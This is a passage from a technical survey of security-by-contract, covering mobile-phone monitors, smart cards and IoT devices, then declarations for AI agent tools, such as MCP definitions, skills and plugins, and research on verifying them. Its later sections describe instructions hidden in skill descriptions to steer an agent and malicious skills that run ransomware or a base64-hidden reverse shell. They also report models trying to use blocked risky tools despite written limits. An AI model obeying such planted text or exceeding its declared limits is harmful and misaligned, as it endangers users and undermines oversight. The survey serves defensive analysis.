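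In *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java*, Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2014) prove that no inliner can solve this problem for every policy. They identify a class of *race-free* policies, which are, roughly, those insensitive to the order of actions that threads perform concurrently. For a policy outside this class, an inliner must be either insecure or not transparent, meaning that it interferes with acceptable behaviour. For race-free policies, they construct an inliner that is secure, conservative and transparent.

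The byte policy is not race-free. With the count at 950, it allows thread 2 to send 50 bytes if that call begins before thread 1's call returns, but forbids the same call if it begins afterwards. A policy writer can fix this by adding the length of the array to the count in the BEFORE clause, in the same step as the test. The order of the calls then doesn't affect the total. However, a call that sends only part of its array still uses up the allowance for all of it.

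The rule for MobileJam, the traffic-jam reporter, is also race-free. It allows connections to only one address, so no decision depends on what the program has done before.

Other rules are harder to repair, such as the one that forbids the Snake game to send data over the network after it has read the phone's memory. If the monitor releases the lock before the call, one thread can get approval to send an array, and another can then read the phone's memory and copy the contents into that array before the transmission starts. Holding the lock throughout the call prevents this, because the second thread cannot read the memory until the first has finished sending. The delay seems well justified for a rule that protects private data.

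Dam and colleagues suggest reducing such delays by dividing the security state into independent parts, each with its own lock. The contract for the chess game, for example, has one counter for bytes and another for text messages. With separate locks, a text message would not have to wait for a slow network transmission.

The 2014 paper also discusses how to certify inlined programs that use several threads, which Dam and Lundblad's proof-carrying system could not handle. With suitable annotations, a verifier would need to examine only the inserted pieces of code and could treat each as if it ran alone.

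### What monitoring costs

Only one of the monitors described here has a measured overhead. Dam and colleagues tested their 2010 inliner on a Sony Ericsson W810i phone, with a program that called an empty method a million times. The loop took 407 milliseconds without a monitor and 1,358 milliseconds with one, so the monitor added 951 nanoseconds to each call. The test policy had a BEFORE and an AFTER clause for the method, with two guards each.

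This more than triples the time for an empty method, but methods that send messages or open connections already take far longer. A program that makes a thousand monitored calls per second would spend about 0.1% of its time on the checks. The test did not measure how long threads wait for the lock, which could matter far more in a program that makes slow network calls from several threads.

The same inliner enforced policies on four applications from the S3MS case studies. ImageExchange shares pictures over Bluetooth, and its policy allows it to send only the file the user last approved. BatallaNaval is a battleship game played by text message, and its policy sets a fixed limit on the number of messages. The other two were Snake and MobileJam. The inliner ran on a PC with a 1.83 GHz processor.

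| | ImageExchange | Snake | MobileJam | BatallaNaval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-relevant calls | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Original size | 35.2 KB | 23.2 KB | 196.2 KB | 81.8 KB |
| Increase in size | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Time to inline | 0.56 s | 0.48 s | 1.80 s | 1.25 s |

The programs barely grow because each contains few security-relevant calls. Inlining was also much faster than with Dam and Lundblad's tool, although that tool rewrote a larger version of Snake. Inlining would take longer on a phone, but Dam and colleagues note that the phone could also have a web service rewrite the program during installation.

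ImageExchange is a practical example of a policy that suits monitoring but not matching. The monitor has to record which file the user approved, and because the number of possible files is unlimited, the policy's automaton can have infinitely many states. Dam and colleagues had to adapt the Bluetooth and user-interface libraries slightly to make the policy convenient to write.

Desmet and colleagues report only that the slowdown from the .NET prototype is "small", based on preliminary experience, and that it depends strongly on the policy's complexity. The prototype's overhead per call could differ considerably from the 951 nanoseconds measured for Java, because each check involves a separate decision point and state service. Martinelli and colleagues give no timings for their modified Java runtime.

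## What the S3MS prototypes did and what followed them

The S3MS partners combined signatures, matching and inlining in one system for .NET phones. *A Flexible Security Architecture to Support Third-party Applications on Mobile Devices* (Massacci and Naliuka, 2007) reports an implementation on a Windows Mobile device.

### From a policy text to a running program

A matcher needs the policy as a graph of states and transitions, while a monitor needs it as executable code. In the system Desmet and colleagues describe, the policy's author writes one text, and a tool called the Policy Manager compiles it into both forms. The author can also leave one form out. For example, the rule for the picture-sharing program ImageExchange can have infinitely many states, so it could ship as executable code only.

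The Policy Manager sends the results to the phone's protected store, which other applications cannot access. If the phone has a trusted platform module (a chip for security functions), the hardware enforces this protection.

Suppose Alice starts Weather for the first time, and no third party has certified it:

1. The phone's application loader passes Weather to a deployer, which checks whether the phone has already signed the program with its own key. It has not.
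2. The deployer sends Weather to the compliance engine, which has one module for each technique and tries them in turn until one succeeds.
3. The signature module finds no certificate for Alice's policy.
4. The matching module finds that Weather's contract satisfies the policy.
5. The engine signs Weather with the phone's key and runs it.

The next time Alice opens Weather, the deployer recognises the phone's signature and skips the checks. HappyBirthday fails at steps 3 and 4, so the engine inlines a monitor and signs the rewritten program. Inlining always comes last because it never fails but has drawbacks that the other techniques avoid. Desmet and colleagues don't specify which of the other two comes first. Developers can add more modules, such as one that checks proofs.

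The phone's signature shows only that an application matched the policy in force when the phone signed it. If Alice later lowers her limit to zero messages, Weather no longer matches her policy, but it still has a valid signature and runs without a monitor. The phone would have to discard its old signatures, perhaps by changing its key whenever the policy changes. Desmet and colleagues don't describe this step.

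### Who chooses the policy

Operators and employers would write the policies, and users would mostly choose among them. *An Inline Monitoring System for .NET Mobile Devices* (Dragoni, Massacci and Naliuka, 2008) shows a phone with a menu of four ready-made policies for a game. One allows any connection, another limits the number of text messages and megabytes, a third allows some use of the mobile data network, and the last allows no connections. The user picks a policy when installing a program, and the phone inlines a monitor for that policy into the program.

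A menu is much easier to use than ConSpec, but the user still has to know whether a chess game needs to send messages. Massacci said in *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute* that operators, developers and users do not all have to agree. An operator can monitor programs that violate its policies, and users can make agreements with application providers without involving the operator.

### What ran on real phones

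Dragoni and colleagues prepared two demonstrations on HTC P3600 phones. In the first, Bob and Anna download an online role-playing game and choose the same policy, but Anna receives a malicious copy that tries to download large amounts of data in the background. Bob's copy works normally, while Anna's crashes. In the second, they play chess by text message. Anna's phone has no monitor, so her copy can send any number of messages. Bob's phone stops the game when it exceeds his message limit.

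Both demonstrations used inlining on the phone, with policies written in the temporal logic 2D-LTL. Neither used ConSpec, contracts or matching. Massacci and Siahaan timed the matcher separately on the same model of phone. KTH built another prototype to generate and check proofs. It was due at the end of February 2008 and was delivered two weeks later, according to Lundblad's *Prototype Description Report Proof Generator / Verifier* (2008).

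*The S3MS.NET Run Time Monitor* (Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, 2009) describes the finished monitoring tool. When a program attempts a forbidden call, the monitor blocks the call and throws a security exception. The program then crashes, as Anna's game did, unless it handles the exception. The project team tried the tool on the chess program and the role-playing game and noticed no slowdown. Students in Leuven also used it to enforce policies on an e-mail program.

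The tool's developers say that writing a correct policy is much like programming, so they suggest that others build graphical languages that compile to ConSpec or 2D-LTL. They also concede that a limit on network traffic, like the 1,000-byte policy in their earlier paper, can be hard or even impossible to express. A single call may look up an address or follow a redirect, and the policy would have to predict how many bytes all of this will send.

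Commercial use was still a plan in early 2008. According to *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute*, France Telecom, a project partner, was finishing a report on commercial exploitation, and Telecom Italia had expressed interest. The project was trademarking "security-by-contract" and would then discuss what investment it needed. Massacci was confident that the market would receive it well.

Massacci and his co-authors look back on the phone work in papers from 2012 and 2021, but they name no phone maker or operator that adopted it and don't discuss why. They do mention obstacles to particular techniques. Dragoni and colleagues chose inlining because replacing the phone's virtual machine would have required an agreement with Microsoft or Sun. Gadyatskaya and colleagues, discussing Android, raise the business problem that if an inlined program fails, nobody knows whether the developer or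 whoever rewrote it is liable.

### Smart cards that check new programs

A SIM card can hold several small programs, called applets, from companies that don't trust each other. The smart-card checker that Gadyatskaya and colleagues built controls which applets may use each other's services. Besides the services an applet offers and calls and the callers it authorises, its contract can list services that it cannot work without. Here are the contracts for the payment applet, Purse, and the ticketing applet, Transport:

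| | Purse | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | payment | – |
| Calls | – | Purse's payment service |
| Authorises | Transport to call payment | – |
| Cannot work without | – | – |

The card's policy is the collection of contracts from the applets already installed, rather than a separately written policy, because the card protects those applets from each other.

When Transport arrives, the card scans Transport's code for instructions that can call another applet and checks that Transport's contract lists each service called. It then checks that Purse has authorised Transport, that any installed applet able to call Transport's services has Transport's permission, and that every service Transport needs to work is available. If any check fails, the card removes Transport.

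The card also checks later changes. It blocks the removal of an applet that provides a service another applet cannot work without. Purse's owner can authorise a new caller by updating the contract. Previously, the list of callers was part of Purse's code, so any change meant reinstalling Purse. The owner cannot withdraw an authorisation while an applet that uses it is still on the card.

Gadyatskaya and colleagues write that the phone version essentially did not check code against its contract and relied on the provider's signature. They overlook KTH's proofs, but their account fairly describes the .NET prototype.

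A card manufacturer integrated the checker into a real SIM card with an Infineon chip. The manufacturer kept its software secret, so the researchers developed the checker against a substitute library. During integration, they found that a memory buffer they had hoped to use was unavailable while an applet was loading, so they had to find another solution.

The checker took up 8 KB on the card, and its policy data needed another 390 bytes. It could handle ten applets with up to eight services each. The largest test applet, for electronic identity cards, was 11.2 KB and contained 81 methods. Gadyatskaya and colleagues did not measure loading times, but argue that the time added by the check is insignificant compared with the rest of the loading process.

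Because these lists have no counters, Purse can authorise Transport to take payments but cannot limit their number. Gadyatskaya and colleagues acknowledge that their policies are simple but consider them sufficient for the intended applications and substantial for such a small device.

Applets from different companies rarely shared a card. *High-level algorithms and data structures requirements for security-by-contract on Java cards* attributes this to the lack of a way to control their interactions after a card had been issued. By 2012, Gadyatskaya and colleagues saw an opportunity to use their checker. Most companies were not ready to give up certification for their most sensitive applets, but the industry was starting to allow less sensitive ones onto cards without it. Those applets still had to pass security checks before loading, and the card could do some of those checks itself.

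### Contracts with probabilities on Android

Fabio Martinelli, who had worked on the S3MS Java runtime, also worked on the Android version that Aldini and colleagues published in 2020. It supports contracts that give each action a probability, as well as state machines with probabilities on their transitions, which let a policy restrict sequences of actions. These state machines are closer to ConSpec than the smart-card lists are.

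Aldini and colleagues built an Android app that intercepts other apps' calls and can record them, block them or change their results. It covers text messages, web connections and access to the contact list, among other actions. The app works only on rooted phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Its developers regard it as a research tool, though they suggest that a company could install it on its employees' phones.

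The researchers derived contracts by running each test app ten times and calculating how often it performed each action, so developers did not have to declare anything. They compared these contracts with policies such as "at most 10% of actions may be text messages". The paper gives a total of 270 malware samples from eight families, but the numbers in its table add up to 175. It also covers 13 genuine apps.

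The results were good for text messages. A limit of 10% caught all six malware families that sent them and flagged only two genuine apps, both text-message managers. WhatsApp passed because it sent only one message, to register the user.

Limits on web connections worked much less well. The spyware family Kmin failed only when the limit was 20% or lower, and at 20% nine of the 13 genuine apps failed too, including YouTube and Google Maps. A separate rule prohibited connections to numerical addresses, which the researchers considered typical of spyware. It caught none of the malware but caught both web browsers.

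Aldini and colleagues report that enforcement was generally less restrictive than these comparisons suggest. They say the genuine apps kept their desired functions because many of their connections only fetched advertisements, which is plausible for a calculator but less so for a web browser.

### Lamps, locks and cameras

Household devices such as lamps and cameras often accept requests from anything on the same network and can contact any address on the Internet. Giaretta, Dragoni and Massacci (2019), in *IoT Security Configurability with Security-by-Contract*, proposed that each device carry a contract and that a trusted computer on the local network, called a fog node, store the policy. They described a prototype in *S×C4IoT* (2021).

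These contracts are again lists of services. Each rule names the device, the network it applies to, the services the device offers there, who may use them, and which services of other devices it calls. A smart lamp could have two rules:

| | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | switching on and off | – |
| Who may use it | any device | – |
| Calls | – | the manufacturer's update service |

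If malware takes over the lamp and makes it send a flood of traffic to a website that isn't in its contract, the fog node can detect this and disconnect the lamp. But the contract doesn't limit how often the lamp may call the update service, so the malware could flood that service instead. A ConSpec contract could include such a limit.

Matching also covers the data that devices pass on. If a camera shares its pictures only with a button on the wall, the button may not use them to provide a service to a third device unless the camera's contract allows that device too. However, Giaretta and colleagues admit that malware on the button could hide a picture inside an ordinary status report, and the fog node would not detect it.

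Contracts can also cause trouble when they change. In one example, the maker of a smart lock releases an update that restricts unlocking to the local network. The update arrives while the owner is out, and when the owner comes home, a phone connected through the Internet no longer opens the door.

The prototype was a Java program with simulated devices. Giaretta and colleagues did not implement the proof that a device's software keeps to its contract, and instead gave each simulated device a true-or-false value for whether its proof was valid. The experiments therefore tested the overhead of sending and matching contracts, but not whether a device could show that its contract was true.

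Sending a message took about 2.5 milliseconds without a contract and 28.9 milliseconds with a 64-rule contract that the recipient had to check. The check itself took only about 7 milliseconds, and the researchers suspected that their messaging software caused much of the remaining delay. They also attached the contract to every message, whereas a real system could check it once at the start of a conversation.

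A contract with one rule took up 379 bytes. One with eight rules took up 3,069 bytes, about 9% of the storage on an Arduino Uno, a cheap circuit board common in small devices. The proof would need more space, and Giaretta and colleagues concede that the scheme might not be feasible on the smallest devices.

They also recognise that manufacturers would have to adopt such contracts as a standard. In the meantime, their system can use Manufacturer Usage Description files, an existing Internet standard in which a manufacturer lists the addresses and ports a device needs. They tried to convert 28 of these files into contracts, but the files contained too little information for the contracts to be complete. As a fallback, the fog node can identify the type of device and assign a standard contract, such as one that keeps every camera off the Internet.

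## How to write a contract for an agent tool

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that searches a mailbox or a server that edits documents. Many tools come from developers the user doesn't know, so the agent's host (the application that runs the agent) has the same problem as Alice's phone. Agent tools already come with declarations, but developers write these mainly to help the model choose a tool and call it correctly, so they contain only part of what a contract needs.

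### What an MCP tool declares

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that dates from November 2024. Its main programming toolkits get nearly half a billion downloads a month (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*). The current version is 2026-07-28, and the next is due on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

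A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server sends the host a definition of each tool it offers. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an argument schema, which lists the arguments and can restrict their values. The developer can add a display title, icons, a schema for the results, and hints about the tool's behaviour.

A tool that sends mail within one company might have this definition:

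```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Send a message to a colleague at example.com. Sends at most 3 messages per session.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "user":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9._-]+$" },
      "domain": { "const": "example.com" },
      "text":   { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["user", "domain", "text"],
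    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

The schema accepts only one domain, and only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in the user's name. Developers have had many such restrictions to choose from since July 2026, when MCP began allowing every keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). But a schema covers one call at a time, and the definition has no field for a count, so the limit of three messages appears only in the description, where software can't reliably check it.

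The hints, which MCP calls annotations, answer four yes-or-no questions:

- `readOnlyHint`: does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? (default: no)
- `destructiveHint`: can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? (default: yes)
- `idempotentHint`: is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? (default: no)
- `openWorldHint`: does the tool deal with people or systems outside a closed domain? (default: yes)

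A tool without hints therefore counts as one that may delete data and contact anyone. The mail tool sets `destructiveHint` to false because sending a message adds something, even though nobody can unsend it.

Hosts must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Under the stricter wording in the documentation for MCP's C# toolkit (Model Context Protocol, *Class ToolAnnotations*), hosts must never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. A dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol's maintainers recall in a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that one of its creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, raised this problem when the hints were first proposed. He thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered what a host could do with it otherwise. The eventual compromise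 let each host decide how much weight to give the hints. S3MS addressed this problem with compliance evidence, but an MCP tool definition has no field for such evidence.

### What skills and plugins declare

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. Each skill has a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a few lines of metadata.

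The Agent Skills specification requires a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The author may add a licence, a note on requirements such as network access, and any other data in a free-form field. There is also an experimental field, `allowed-tools`, which comes closest to a contract. Willison (2025), a software developer who called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", quotes its example:

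```
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read
```

This line covers file reading and shell commands that begin with `git` or `jq`. The specification calls the listed tools "pre-approved", which could mean either that the skill may use no other tools, as in a contract, or that the agent may use these without asking and must ask about the rest.

The specification also doesn't define how hosts should use the field. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's own products differ: Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool calls, while the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. The user approves a skill based on the actions it declares, but the specification doesn't require the declaration to be complete or hosts to enforce it, so every installed skill can also use any other action available to the agent.

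ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, had stricter declarations. A plugin's manifest contained descriptions, a login method, contact details and a link to an OpenAPI file, which listed every request that ChatGPT could send to the plugin's server, with the type of each argument. The sample manifest in Witivio's *Plugin creation process* is for a to-do list that users can add to, remove from and view. OpenAI reviewed plugins before publishing them. It also required developers to ask for the user's confirmation before certain requests that send data, according to documentation quoted in a forum post, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*

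Li and colleagues consider plugins the only widely deployed mechanism whose manifest restricted a tool to a declared and reviewable set of actions. This seems too generous, because the manifest restricted which requests ChatGPT could send to the server, but a to-do server that sold its users' lists would still have complied with it.

OpenAI shut these plugins down in April 2024. It now uses "plugin" for packages of skills, MCP servers and optional user interfaces, so the newer declarations apply to those packages.

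### How these declarations compare with ConSpec

| | MCP tool definition | Skill metadata | ChatGPT plugin manifest | ConSpec contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it list the calls? | Calls from the agent to the tool | Optionally, the tools the skill may use | Requests from ChatGPT to the plugin | Restricted calls from the program to the platform |
| Does it limit arguments? | Yes, with JSON Schema | Sometimes, with patterns such as `git:*` | Yes, with types | Yes, with guards |
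| Does it count calls? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does it order events? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does it bind the host? | No, the hints are only advice | Depends on the host | Yes, for requests to the plugin | Yes, the device must match it or enforce its own policy |

None of the three agent formats can express limits on the number or order of a tool's actions, because none has a security state. An MCP developer can forbid a message to the wrong domain, but has no machine-readable way to forbid a fourth message, or any message after the tool has read a private file.

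An S3MS contract restricts the calls a program makes to the phone, whereas an MCP definition lists the calls an agent can make to a tool. For example, the definition of `send_mail` specifies the format of the host's requests, but not which files the tool reads or which servers it contacts.

### A contract for the mail tool

In ConSpec style, with the bounds left out, the mail tool's contract could be:

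```
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
  int sent = 0;

BEFORE Mail.Send(string user, string domain, string text)
PERFORM
  sent < 3 && domain.equals("example.com")  -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

The agent calls the tool through `send_mail`, and the tool's code calls a mail service through `Mail.Send`. The developer can't promise that an agent will call `send_mail` only three times, because that depends on the model, but can write code that blocks a fourth message.

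The domain needs its own argument because ConSpec tests strings only for equality and prefixes, and the domain comes at the end of an e-mail address. If `Mail.Send` took "ann@example.com" as one string, the guard would have to list every permitted address in full.

Splitting the address into a user name and a domain can let an extra recipient through. If the user name is "mallory@example.org,ann", the domain is still example.com, but the joined address is "mallory@example.org,ann@example.com", which a mail program may read as two recipients. ConSpec can't test whether a string contains a comma, but the pattern in the MCP schema can, and it rejects this name when the agent calls the tool. It therefore makes sense to use both notations, with the schema restricting each call's arguments and ConSpec handling counts and order.

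A developer might instead want to allow any domain, as long as all three messages go to the same one. The contract would then have to store the first message's domain in a string variable. A monitor could enforce this easily, but the automaton used for matching would need separate states for every possible domain, which is far too many to list.

If the host's policy allows five messages per session to any domain, the contract matches it, just as Weather's contract matched Alice's policy.

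If the policy allows only two messages, the match fails with this trace:

| Call | Contract's count | Policy's count |
|---|---|---|
| `Mail.Send("ann", "example.com", …)` | 1 | 1 |
| `Mail.Send("bob", "example.com", …)` | 2 | 2 |
| `Mail.Send("carol", "example.com", …)` | 3 | error |

If the tool never needs a third message, its developer can lower the declared limit to two. Otherwise the host has to monitor the tool.

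The contract and the policy must also define a session in the same way. In ConSpec, a session is a single run of one application. MCP had sessions until July 2026, but the current version treats every request separately. A server that needs to connect several calls can issue an identifier, which the model passes back each time. This identifier would be a poor basis for counting messages, because an agent could request a new one and restart the count. The host should define the session, because it can detect when a task begins and ends. If it starts a new local server for each task, the server can count messages until it exits.

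### Tool calls or system calls

The mail contract works only if somebody can see `Mail.Send`. A host always sees the name and arguments of every tool call the agent makes. Rules about these calls are easy to write, and if the tool runs on a remote server, the calls are all the host can observe.

A host that monitors only tool calls doesn't observe what the tool's code does in response. A mail tool should send one message for each `send_mail` call, but a malicious one might send ten, or copy every message to its developer. The host observes the same single call in each case.

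With skills, a host can see even less. The agent often runs a skill's script through a general shell tool, so the only visible call is the command that starts it. Li and colleagues point out that only the script's output enters the model's context (the text it works from), not its source code. They describe a demonstration by security researchers at Cato CTRL that used a skill presented as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

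For code on the user's own machine, the contract could restrict system calls instead, as model-carrying code did. A script in any programming language must make a system call to open a file or a network connection, so a contract that allowed the GIF converter only to read and write images would rule out the download.

But system calls reveal little about an action's purpose. Sending mail appears as a connection to a mail server followed by usually encrypted data. A monitor can check which server the tool contacts, but not who receives the messages or how many there are, since one connection can carry several. A contract written in terms of system calls therefore cannot express either of the mail contract's limits.

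The phones in S3MS avoided this problem because programs had to use the Java platform's own methods to send messages. A host could do something similar by cutting off the tool's network access and giving it a mail service to call. The host would then see every `Mail.Send` and its recipient. This looks like the best level for the mail contract, but somebody has to build such a service for each kind of action, and this approach can't control a tool on somebody else's server.

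### The missing vocabulary

Alice's policy and Weather's contract could refer to the same Java method for sending a text message. Agent tools have no such shared names, because MCP developers name their own tools and a name only has to be unique within one server. One mail tool may be called `send_mail` and another `postMessage`, while two servers may use `search` for unrelated things.

A policy that limits `send_mail` does not limit `postMessage`. A ConSpec policy can also omit a method by mistake, but the problem is worse for agent tools because no platform manual lists all the names, and a server may change its tools at any time.

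The host's owner could keep a table that maps each tool's calls to common events, for example by treating both names as `Mail.Send` and noting which argument holds the recipient. The owner would have to trust whoever maintains the table. Every call to a tool that isn't in the table should need approval, in keeping with MCP's pessimistic defaults.

The four MCP hints are already a small common vocabulary, but they are very coarse. `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish a tool that reads a public web page from one that mails a confidential document. Its meaning also varies, since "outside" can mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer.

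### Declarations that the model reads

An agent's model reads tool descriptions as part of its input, so the wording of a declaration can affect the agent's behaviour. On a phone, only the matching software read a contract. A false contract could mislead that software, but it couldn't change what the program did.

Li and colleagues explain that the host puts every installed skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives at the start. An attacker can hide an instruction in a skill's description, where it can influence the agent even if the agent never uses the skill. A reviewer who studies the skill's main instructions but skims its description could easily miss the hidden instruction.

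The old plugins had a similar weakness. According to the documentation quoted in the forum post, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a compact description of each plugin, hidden from users. Another post, *How are the `ai-plugin.json` and OpenAPI spec converted*, describes how ChatGPT received the list of requests as pseudo-code in its prompt, so even the formal part of the declaration reached the model as text.

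Smith (2026) reports in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* that Anthropic's latest MCP features let developers deliver natural-language instructions along with their tools. These may well help an agent use a tool properly, but the model may not follow an instruction to send at most three messages. A developer who wants software to check the limit has to write it in a formal language, and the host should read that text without passing it to the model.

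### Proposals for richer declarations

By March 2026, developers had submitted five proposals for new Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations or related features, though the MCP interest group that evaluates such ideas counts six. All five were still drafts or proposals that month. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in production.

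The maintainers suggest asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. If it is useful only when true, they think it belongs in the systems that control access or run the tool. By this test, the mail contract shouldn't be an annotation. Its developer could put it in `_meta`, a field for extra data, under a name such as `com.example/contract`. Existing hosts would ignore it, but a company that runs both the host and the servers could start using it immediately.

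A contract might also fit into the "server cards" that *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) mentions. An MCP working group is developing this metadata so that software can find and assess a server without connecting to it, and matching should also take place before any connection.

A capability manifest is a simpler alternative to a ConSpec contract. It lists the kinds of access a tool needs. AgentBound, an access-control system for MCP servers, has a working manifest of permissions. Each entry in a manifest could have a scope and an expiry date, such as "send mail, to example.com, until Friday". An expiry date would help with skills, because a user's approval currently lasts indefinitely, even if the author changes the skill. ConSpec can't express an expiry date because it has no clock.

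In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering and found little work on withdrawing capabilities after a host has granted them. They propose a five-layer design for secure agent platforms based on patterns in those papers, but don't present it as a validated system.

*Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) tests a proposal for contractual skills, which are ordinary SKILL.md files with fixed headings for things such as inputs, permissions, actions that need human approval, and handing work to somebody else. The contract is still prose for the model to read, and Liu stresses that separate software must enforce its limits.

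In the first experiment, eight models carried out 15 invented business tasks, and other models scored the results. All eight scored higher with contractual skills than with no skill or a minimal one. Comparing contractual skills with an ordinary skill containing similar information isolates the effect of the headings. In that comparison, six models scored higher with contractual skills and two scored lower, all by less than 0.1 points.

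Liu then rewrote eight public skills in the contractual format. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%, according to two model judges. The added content, rather than the format, may explain much of this drop, because the experiment didn't test the same information under ordinary headings.

The third experiment is the most relevant to contracts. Liu gave the models simulated tools, including risky ones that always blocked the call, and put pressure on the models to use them. Adding up the results for all eight models gives these totals:

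| Instructions | Attempts to use risky tools |
|---|---|
| No skill | 42 |
| Minimal skill | 4 |
| Ordinary detailed skill | 8 |
| Contractual skill | 6 |

Having any skill made a large difference, but the contractual format did no better than a few lines of basic instructions. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, tried to exceed its limits four times with the contractual skill and twice with no skill. The numbers are too small to rank the three kinds of skill, but they show that a model can read a written limit and still try to exceed it.

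## How to check an agent tool against its declaration

Before a host can rely on the mail tool's contract of three messages per session, somebody has to show that the tool's code complies with it (B ⊆ C in the earlier notation). Agent tools rarely come with such evidence, and most of their declarations are too vague for a full check. Researchers have therefore started with the simpler task of looking for kinds of access that a tool uses but doesn't declare.

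### Declared and actual capabilities

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compare two sets. D contains the capabilities that a skill's metadata declares, and A contains those that its code and instructions use. Both sets draw on the same list of 29 capabilities:

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | outbound web requests, downloading and running code |
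| Files | 7 | reading project files, reading sensitive files, deleting |
| Running programs | 4 | starting a process, evaluating text as code |
| Environment | 3 | reading one environment variable, reading all of them |
| Encoding | 3 | base64, encryption, compression |
| Credentials | 3 | reading, creating or transmitting them |
| Instructions to the agent | 5 | overriding other instructions, concealing actions |

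A capability in A but not in D is undeclared, so the user never agreed to it. A capability in D but not in A is declared but unused, which would not break an S3MS contract because the contract only sets an upper limit.

To find D, the pipeline parses the structured fields in the skill's metadata, uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the description, and combines the results. It finds A similarly, using program analysis for the code and the language model for the instructions. In Python code, the analyser can follow data from a file, through an encoding step, to a network request. In JavaScript and shell scripts, it only searches each file for known patterns, so it misses flows that start in one file and end in another. The instructions need a language model because the agent will carry out a sentence such as "upload the result to this address".

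One malicious skill for editing presentations declares that it reads, writes and lists files. A line in one of its JavaScript files decodes a base64 string and runs it as code. The hidden code gives an attacker's server a command shell on the user's machine and reconnects every 30 seconds. Claude classified the skill as safe, but a fixed rule overrode that verdict because the analyser had found two undeclared capabilities, base64 and code evaluation. The recorded evidence doesn't include the network connection or the shell, which exist only inside the encoded string.

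In a test on 44 real malicious skills, this combination of analysis and language model caught 28, while the same model reading the skills without the analysis caught 14.

Wu and colleagues then ran the comparison on 49,943 skills from the public registry of OpenClaw, an AI agent. They found 250,706 deviations, of which 135,187 were undeclared capabilities. Their main figure, that 80.0% of skills have at least one deviation, includes only deviations that their clustering software could group with similar ones. The share is 91.0% if every deviation is included and skills that share a name are counted separately.

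They also classified 163,754 of the deviations by cause and attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Documentation errors were the largest category, at 38.2%. The oversight figure includes 8,004 ambiguous cases. Excluding them, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

### What the language models leave uncertain

Wu and colleagues used two other language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, to review 167 capability claims extracted from 69 skills. Gemini upheld 73.7% of the claims and GPT-OSS only 48.5%, and the two models agreed on 68.9%. The reviews also suggest that the pipeline finds only about 65–70% of the capabilities present.

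A manual review gave more favourable results. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, independently examined 150 deviations to judge whether the evidence supported the claimed capability. In 28 cases, at least one of them couldn't tell. In the other 122, they judged that the evidence supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of the claims, depending on how their disagreements are counted.

Neither check covers the 72,042 declared but unused capabilities in skills that contain no code, where the pipeline has only compared one piece of prose with another.

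Nobody has validated the labels for intent, and some of the rules behind them look too crude. The first rule labels any deviation that involves instructions to the agent as hijacking. Wu and colleagues report that 96% of undeclared capabilities in this category are adversarial, but the rule makes that result almost inevitable. Another rule labels a credential combined with an outbound connection as credential theft. The analysis doesn't record where a connection goes, so the mail tool could fall under this rule just for logging in to its mail service. The 18.9% is therefore a better estimate of how many deviations deserve a closer look than of how many are malicious.

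### Comparing behaviours

Two skills can use the same capabilities and do different things. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an export command that is documented as producing JSON by default but actually produces CSV. The documented and actual behaviour both involve writing a file, so comparing capabilities doesn't reveal the mismatch.

SkillConsist breaks a skill into records, each with a condition, an affected object, an effect and a location in the package. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, classifies each passage as declaring a behaviour, implementing one or doing both. Program analysis adds records from the code.

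The tool then links related records into one graph for the declarations and another for the implementation, because a short promise such as "synchronises your mail" may correspond to several steps in the code. For each declared behaviour, the tool looks for a connected group of steps that carries it out, and for each group of steps, it looks for a declaration that covers it. It reports a *conflict* if the two sides disagree, an *unimplemented* behaviour if the code lacks something promised, and an *undeclared* behaviour if the code does something that no declaration covers.

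It reports a missing counterpart only after it has searched everything relevant. When Meng and colleagues removed this requirement, false reports rose from 278 to 5,039.

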